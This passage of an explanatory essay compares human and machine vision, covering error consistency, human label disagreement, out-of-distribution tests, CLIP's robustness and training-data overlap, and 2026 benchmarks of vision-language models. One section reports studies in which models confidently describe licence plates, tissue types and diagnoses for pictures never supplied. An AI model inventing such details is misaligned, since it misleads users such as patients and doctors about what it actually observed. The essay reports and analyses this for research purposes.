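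A model that matches people on silhouettes can still do much worse than they do on other visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models and people on problems such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5, one of the four models that matched people on silhouettes, solved 9 of 85 problems (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%.

### When people disagree about the label

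People disagree about some photographs, even though each has one official label. On those photographs, a network that assigns nearly all its probability to the official label may be less like people than one that gives some probability to other labels. The 511,400 judgements that Battleday and colleagues used to test theories of categories make it possible to measure this, because about 50 people labelled each photograph. In 2019 Joshua Peterson and colleagues released the judgements as a dataset called CIFAR-10H and used them to train classifiers.

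Suppose 60% of people call a blurry photograph a cat and 40% call it a dog. In ordinary training, the target for "cat" is 1. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the slope of the loss with respect to the cat score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the next step raises the score. If the targets are instead the shares of people who chose each label, the target for "cat" is 0.6. The slope becomes 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the next step lowers the score. The loss is smallest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4.

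Peterson and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers didn't show human-like uncertainty, while those trained on the human labels did. The retrained classifiers also did better on photographs from other sources and resisted adversarial changes better. So human disagreement contains useful information that is lost when each image gets a single label, such as that a cat looks a bit like a dog.

A label, even a divided one, gives little information about how categories are related. People think of a cat as more like a dog than like a lorry, and of all three as more like each other than like the number seven. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to teach networks such relationships. They trained a teacher model to imitate people's choices when picking the odd one out of three pictures, then used it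 to adjust the representations of other networks.

In one test, the adjusted networks chose the same odd one out as people 65.7% to 68.6% of the time, although people agreed with each other only 61.9% of the time. A network can exceed the human rate by learning the most popular choice, so a higher rate doesn't make it more human than people are. If 70% of people choose one picture and 30% choose another, two random people agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but a network that always makes the popular choice agrees with 70% of them.

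The adjusted networks also coped better with distribution shift, which is a practical reason to make representations more human-like. But human-likeness and accuracy under distribution shift don't always go together. In a 2021 study, Noisy Student was the most accurate network on distorted pictures, yet its errors were among the least similar to people's. In the same study, adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's error consistency with people from 0.178 to 0.240 but lowered its accuracy on distorted pictures from 54.5% to 50.1%.

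### What would a fair comparison be?

Two classifiers can make the same mistakes while using different features. If one detects cows and the other detects grass, both will fail on pictures where fog hides the cows and the grass, so their error consistency will be high. Researchers often call networks the best models of human vision because they predict people's errors and brain activity better than other models do. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that these predictions may rest on features that merely accompany the ones people use.

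They want researchers to run experiments that change one factor at a time, as psychologists do, and they argue that networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments. CORnet-S seems to support them, since it led a benchmark of similarity to the brain yet made nearly the same errors as an ordinary network. More recently, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that current models sometimes rely on different regions of a picture than people do when describing a scene. The objection applies less to the studies of distorted pictures, because the experimenters control what changes. But blurring a picture removes many features at once, so these studies are better at showing that people and networks differ than at showing why.

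Chaz Firestone, who had tested whether people can decipher images that fool networks, worries about the opposite mistake. In a 2020 article, he applied a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. A pianist who plays badly in thick gloves still knows the piece. Similarly, a network and a person may behave differently because of a superficial constraint rather than because one lacks the other's ability. The taxi network, for example, had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of its position on it.

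Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can give machines human limits, for example by blurring a picture to match the limited sharpness of the human eye. They can give people the limits of machines, such as a fixed list of labels. Or they can give each a version of the task that suits it. The researchers in the 2021 study took the second approach when they showed people each picture for a fifth of a second. Most of the networks passed each picture through their layers only once, and the researchers wanted to stop people from going over it repeatedly in their minds.

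How long people see the pictures can change the result. In 2024 Netta Ollikka and colleagues found that people were better than most networks at recognising objects in unusual poses, but did only about as well as the networks when they saw the pictures briefly. A short display is fair for testing whether a network resembles a person's first glance, but unfair to people for testing whether they understand chairs better than a network does, since taking a second look may be part of how they understand them.

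Cameron Buckner adds that critics often compare machines with an idealised person. He had earlier coined the word "anthropofabulation" for scientists' similar habit of judging animals such as chimpanzees against an exaggerated idea of what humans can do. For example, people who say that a child learns a category from a few examples while a network needs thousands may be undercounting the child's examples, because a child who looks at one dog for a minute sees it from many angles and in many positions.

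Buckner's warning is a good reason to test people instead of assuming they would succeed. But it can't account for the differences in error consistency, because those come from comparing machines' answers with the answers real people gave, including their mistakes.

### What is out-of-distribution for a person?

An engineer can, at least in principle, list the pictures a network was trained on. People have no fixed training set, so we can't check whether a picture is out-of-distribution (OOD) for them in the usual sense. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by defining OOD for people as whatever makes them less accurate.

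This gives the scale a clear unit, but a picture can be difficult without being unfamiliar. A photograph with very low contrast gets an extreme score, even though everyone has tried to recognise objects at dusk. People labelled sketches about as well as ordinary photographs, and most people have looked at drawings since childhood, but a sketch may be out-of-distribution (OOD) for a network trained only on photographs. The scale is therefore better suited to choosing equally hard pictures than to deciding what is new to a person.

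Faces are a clearer case, because people see so many of them and almost all are upright. In 1969 the psychologist Robert Yin showed that people find many kinds of picture harder to remember upside down, but that the effect is much larger for faces. In 1980 Peter Thompson turned the eyes and mouth upside down in a photograph of Margaret Thatcher. The result looks grotesque upright, but when the whole photograph is upside down, most people notice little wrong with it, so they are less accurate without being aware of it.

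Experts can also miss unfamiliar things in the pictures they know best. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for small growths in lung scans, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. Twenty of them didn't report seeing it, although it was far larger than the growths. The radiologists knew that a gorilla doesn't belong in a lung scan, but their attention was on the growths, so this is a failure of performance in Firestone's sense.

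Orientation matters less for ordinary objects. In the data that Xu and colleagues analysed, people were measurably worse at labelling upside-down pictures but not sideways ones. Each condition had only four people, however, so a small drop for sideways pictures could have gone undetected. Geirhos and colleagues reported that turning pictures sideways cut the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by 50%.

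In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) looked for pictures that would be new to both people and machines. The web pictures used to train models already include plenty of blur and noise, so the researchers invented six distortions that are more artificial. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other small photographs, one breaks it into bent vertical lines, and another covers it with stickers. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers, with two and a half seconds to view each picture.

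The best model was far more accurate than the best person when stickers or geometric shapes covered the object, or when a checkerboard lay over the picture. The two were about equal on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on the most severe version of the vertical lines. Only a few years earlier, people had easily outperformed networks on distorted pictures.

Error consistency between people and the models ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models succeed by using strategies that people don't, probably including clues from the background. That may be right, but a model's high accuracy also limits how closely its errors can match people's on this measure. A model that uses the surrounding water to identify a boat covered in stickers has an ability that people lack under those conditions, but it may have the same weakness as the classifier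 that recognised cows by the grass around them.

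## Have larger models and training sets closed the gap?

In 2019, the leading image classifiers had typically trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. Some current models have trained on billions of pictures, usually together with text, and are much better at classifying pictures that the older networks got wrong. They may understand more of what they classify, but larger training sets also contain more of the pictures that used to be unfamiliar, so the models could be scoring higher just because less of the test is new to them.

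### Accuracy on a line

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the process that had produced ImageNet's test set. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same labelling task. Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, usually by 10 to 13 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 new pictures, chance could account for only about one point of the drop.

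An obvious suspect was the old test set itself, because researchers had spent years choosing designs that scored well on it. If that were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. The results for all the models roughly followed one formula:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They could nearly restore the original scores by using only the easiest pictures they had collected.

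Accuracy fell ten points on such a faithful copy of the test, so it should fall further on a deliberately different one. People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. So for *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid thousands of people to photograph household objects at home, and chose the room, the viewpoint and the object's rotation at random. The collection has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, six leading networks scored 40–45 points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, a standard network, got 29% right. In a preliminary check, seven people got about 95%.

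The objects were ordinary, and most of the drop in accuracy came from how people had placed and photographed them. When the researchers kept only the rooms, rotations and viewpoints on which the networks did best, accuracy mostly returned to normal. Training on some of the new pictures helped less than similar training does on other datasets. Retraining ResNet-152's last layer on 16 of the new pictures per category raised its accuracy to 45%, and using 64 per category raised it to only 50%.

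In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that Recht and colleagues' formula was one case of a more general pattern. They trained or collected more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy under a distribution shift. After they rescaled the axes, the points usually fell close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models and the re-collected test set, R² was 0.996. On some datasets, even methods that just look up the most similar training pictures fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, changing a network's size or adding more pictures from the same source only moved a model along the line.

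An ordinary test score often predicts accuracy on somewhat different pictures too, so it is more informative than the sceptics suggest. But the pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues also trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides, and networks that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the pattern, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse on the changed data.

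### Why CLIP rose above the line

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first model to rise clearly above the line on many of these tests. It trained on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. One network computes a representation of the picture, and another does the same for the text. Training makes each picture's representation more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. To label a new picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, without needing any of ImageNet's training pictures.

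Researchers measure the improvement as effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under a shift minus the accuracy the line predicts from its ordinary score. For example, the line predicts that a model with 75% on ImageNet will get about 63% on the re-collected test. CLIP models lost only about 6 points on that test, so one with 75% would get about 69%, an effective robustness of about 6 points. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts shrank by up to 75%. Natural shifts arise without computer editing, such as new viewpoints or sketches. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally had no such advantage on the other kinds of shift tested.

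CLIP's developers suggested that a model can't exploit accidental patterns in a dataset it never trained on. But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
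|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | Earlier experiments with random subsets of a training set | None |
| Language during training | 463,622 ImageNet pictures, used once with captions and once with labels | None |
| Phrases used for labelling | More than 100 experiments with different wordings | No real gain |
| The loss function | Networks trained on ImageNet with similar losses but no text | Little or none |
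| Source of the pictures | Networks trained on Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet | Large |

In the most informative experiment, the researchers trained a network on about 15 million Flickr photographs without any text. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier, using labels they got by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet categories. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under the shifts. A CLIP model trained on the same photographs with all their captions did hardly better, scoring 37.9% and 19.9%. Language had helped mainly by making it easy to gather varied pictures, since nobody had to label them by hand.

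Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to the diversity of the training data. Their experiments show that the source of the pictures matters, but a diverse collection could help either by forcing a network to learn features that work in many settings or simply by containing pictures like those in the test.

### Sketches in the training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked the second possibility using LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures that other researchers had used to train a version of CLIP. They compared LAION-400M with a standard test made of sketches of ImageNet's categories. About 3.1% of the test sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training data, correctly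 labelling up to 69% of those with a duplicate, compared with 35% of those with no close counterpart.

They then tested how much of CLIP's advantage came from close matches in its training data. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training pictures. A new CLIP model trained on the rest labelled 44.8% of the sketches correctly, down from 50.2%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would get about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage over such a model.

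But the remaining pictures still included many sketches. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the researchers had deleted similar sketches of dogs, but sketches of cats and chairs could stay. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and cartoons) or ambiguous, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of a LAION set without duplicates, or about 16 million pictures, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. When they trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that were almost all natural photographs, it did much worse on renditions. They conclude that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of coping with unfamiliar kinds of picture.

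"Illusion" is too strong a word for the earlier result. If a model trains on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, and then recognises a sketch of a dog, it has combined two things it learned separately. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) calls this compositional generalization and distinguishes it from domain generalization, in which the whole style is new. The two experiments suggest that CLIP handles new combinations fairly well but does much worse when the style is new. Recognising new combinations is still an ability that a table of stored pictures would lack.

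### What is out-of-distribution for a model trained on the web?

Sketches are out-of-distribution (OOD) for a network trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, because its training data includes them. The popular OOD tests are still called that, but a high score no longer shows, as it did in 2019, that a model can handle kinds of images missing from its training data.

Different kinds of pictures are also hard to separate. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ask, for example, whether a photograph of a tattoo counts as a sketch. When they required their classifiers to be 98% precise, 64% of the LAION pictures were classed as ambiguous. The test sets were mixed too, and in several of them at least 5% of the pictures were of the wrong kind. For a model trained on much of the web, it is therefore better to treat a picture's familiarity as a matter of degree, which researchers can measure by finding the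 most similar training pictures.

That measurement requires access to the training data, which companies usually keep secret for their strongest models. Researchers can still take precautions. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet picture so that anyone could search a training set for leaked copies. The safest choice is to use pictures that have never been online.

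### Where the strongest models stand

The best current evidence on overall ability comes from *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. These general-purpose models give written answers to questions about pictures. The table shows their scores on six groups of tasks, alongside human scores reported by the benchmarks' makers.

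| Task | GPT-6 Astra | The other five models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 77.0 | 69.6–72.7 | 98.9 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 64.0–77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 |
| Reasoning in three dimensions and across views | 89.6 | 66.8–77.2 | 94.1 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 14.1–23.1 | 82.0 |

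Rasheed and colleagues chose hard benchmarks, so 77% is not the accuracy to expect on everyday photographs. GPT-6 Astra matches people at spatial reasoning on a flat picture and comes close when it has to combine several views, which was very hard for older models. The gap is larger for recognition, which is supposed to be the basic skill, and it is very large for microscope images. The researchers noticed that models could often find the right structure in a tissue image but not identify its type.

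Some of these abilities have improved quickly on smaller tests. *VISTA* (2026) gave models six views of household appliances and their parts and asked which side was the front. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 38 of 68 items right, and GPT-5.4 got 63. In *VRIQ* (2026), a set of visual reasoning puzzles, three leading 2026 models averaged 53.1%, compared with 26.8% for 17 others. Most of the models Athreya and Malladi tested were already more accurate than people on their black silhouettes.

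These results show that current models don't share all the weaknesses of the 2019 networks. But the networks tested on ObjectNet received only the picture. A model that also receives a question may be able to answer it without using the picture.

### Answers about pictures that aren't there

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked models 200 questions about pictures without attaching any. The questions covered 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to licence plates. They counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any uncertainty. Models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to 90–100%.

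The answers were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading BYR 3342 and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. In another test, researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. It diagnosed a disease more often than it called the image normal or declined to answer, and its diagnoses included heart attacks and skin cancer. That test was a little unfair, because the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached. Models also detected the missing image more often in chat apps than through the programming interface. Still, a doctor would notice that there was no X-ray, and a system that describes one anyway can't be basing its description on the patient.

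Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six popular benchmarks, with and without the pictures. They define a mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures × 100%

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 43.9% of 2,000 questions on a medical benchmark without pictures. With pictures it scored 65.5%, a gain of only 21.6 points. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without pictures divided by its accuracy with them, was 67%. The average mirage score was 70–80%. The researchers report that in every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without pictures was greater than the gain from adding them.

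This comparison makes the models look worse than it should because it counts lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%, and pictures could add at most another 50 points. The medical questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 45.5 points above that with pictures and 23.9 points above it, or about half as much, without them.

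The claim about every combination also conflicts with counts elsewhere in the paper. By those counts, Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% without pictures and 77.8% with them on the same medical benchmark, a gain of 39.9 points. Its results on a microscopy benchmark conflict with the claim in the same way. The counts may come from separate runs, and the claim holds for the other seven combinations they cover. Even with these corrections, models could answer a surprisingly large share of "visual" questions from the text alone.

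The researchers also trained a small language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it scored higher than every leading model they compared it with, and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. Since the model never received an X-ray, the benchmark must contain other patterns that reveal the answers.

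When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they left the picture out without comment. They suggest that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as though a picture is present, but they say they haven't identified the mechanism. The result shows that a test that asks a model to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer from the text alone.

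Finally, the researchers deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without a picture, which left only about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions from a university-level benchmark, the models still scored 67–73% with the pictures, so they clearly use pictures when a question requires them. On the microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This drop probably overstates its weakness, because the deletions also removed questions that models had guessed correctly by luck and kept questions whose wording leads models to a wrong answer.

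### Where the text-only answers come from

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a model can answer a question without using the image or video. It may rely on facts learned in training, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or it may exploit patterns in the benchmark's questions. In one benchmark about videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions was "2". Another had questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera, and books were the answer in 60 of 64 questions.

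To measure the regularities, Brown and colleagues divided a benchmark's questions into five parts. They trained a language model on the text and answers of four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each part. This training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on the room benchmark. It barely raised the score on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions there without pictures. Those answers therefore came mostly from knowledge GPT-4o already had.

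A larger model usually knows more, so it can score higher on a visual benchmark without understanding the images any better. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of one vision-language model. On MMMU, enlarging its language model raised the score by more than adding the pictures did. On the room benchmark, the text-only score stayed flat as the model grew, and the gains came from vision. More training can also raise a score without improving vision. When Brown and colleagues trained another model on 10,000 extra questions like those in the room benchmark, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

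Benchmarks can avoid much of this. For *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language, and rewrote or removed those that models could answer without the accompanying picture. More than a quarter of the pictures came from the question writers' private collections, so the models couldn't have trained on copies of those from the web. Random guessing scores 16.8%.

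| Model | With pictures | Without pictures | Share of above-chance score kept without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9 | 27.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.6 | 17.9 | 2% |

The screening was bound to lower the models' scores without pictures, but it could not have produced their high scores with pictures, so both models used the pictures for most of their answers. The high mirage scores in the earlier study came largely from flaws in the benchmarks.

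### Understanding or coverage?

CLIP performed poorly on renditions after training almost entirely on photographs, which is the strongest evidence that scale mainly widens the range of data a model has seen. Its accuracy on sketches also rose steadily with their similarity to its training pictures. Current models are weakest on microscope images, which are presumably much rarer on the web than photographs of furniture. More data of the same kind only moves a model along Miller and colleagues' line.

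Training-set coverage doesn't fully explain these results, though. CLIP kept most of its advantage on sketches when trained without the images that most closely matched the test set, and the newest models answer questions about private photographs. No training set contains every combination of object, style, viewpoint and background, so a model that handles many new combinations must have learned something about the parts.

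Wider coverage can also produce understanding. If the training pictures show cows on beaches, in barns and in cartoons as well as in fields, grass predicts the label poorly, so training is more likely to teach the network what the animal looks like. On an ability-based account, a model that handles more kinds of picture understands more, whatever the reason. On a model-based account, understanding depends on whether the network uses one representation of a cow in all these settings or has learned a separate rule for each.

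Researchers could separate the two explanations by training models of several sizes on increasingly varied photographs while excluding all sketches. Suppose a small model gets 60% on photographs and 20% on sketches, and a large one gets 80% on photographs. For the large model, the line predicts 35% on sketches. If the large model gets about 35%, scale has only moved it along the line. If it gets 60% without training on any sketches, it has learned something about objects that doesn't depend on style. If its score jumps only after researchers add sketches to the training set, coverage is the better explanation. The collections that Mayilvahanan and colleagues built make such experiments possible, although their sorting was not perfect.

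Nobody outside the companies that build the strongest models can retrain them, so outside researchers need a different test. They could alter a familiar object so that a model relying on general knowledge would give the wrong answer. For example, they could edit a photograph of a dog to give it a fifth leg, then ask the model how many legs the dog in the picture has.

| | Normal dog | Dog with five legs | No picture |
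|---|---|---|---|
| A model that relies on the picture | 4 | 5 | Points out that there is no picture |
| A model that relies on what it knows about dogs | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An ordinary benchmark contains only the first column, where the two models are indistinguishable. The alterations would have to be new and varied, because a model could also learn about five-legged dogs from the web. A wrong answer could come from poor counting, so the researcher should include a picture of an invented animal with five legs. If a model counts that animal's legs correctly but answers four for the dog, the error comes from its knowledge of dogs overriding the picture, not from poor counting.
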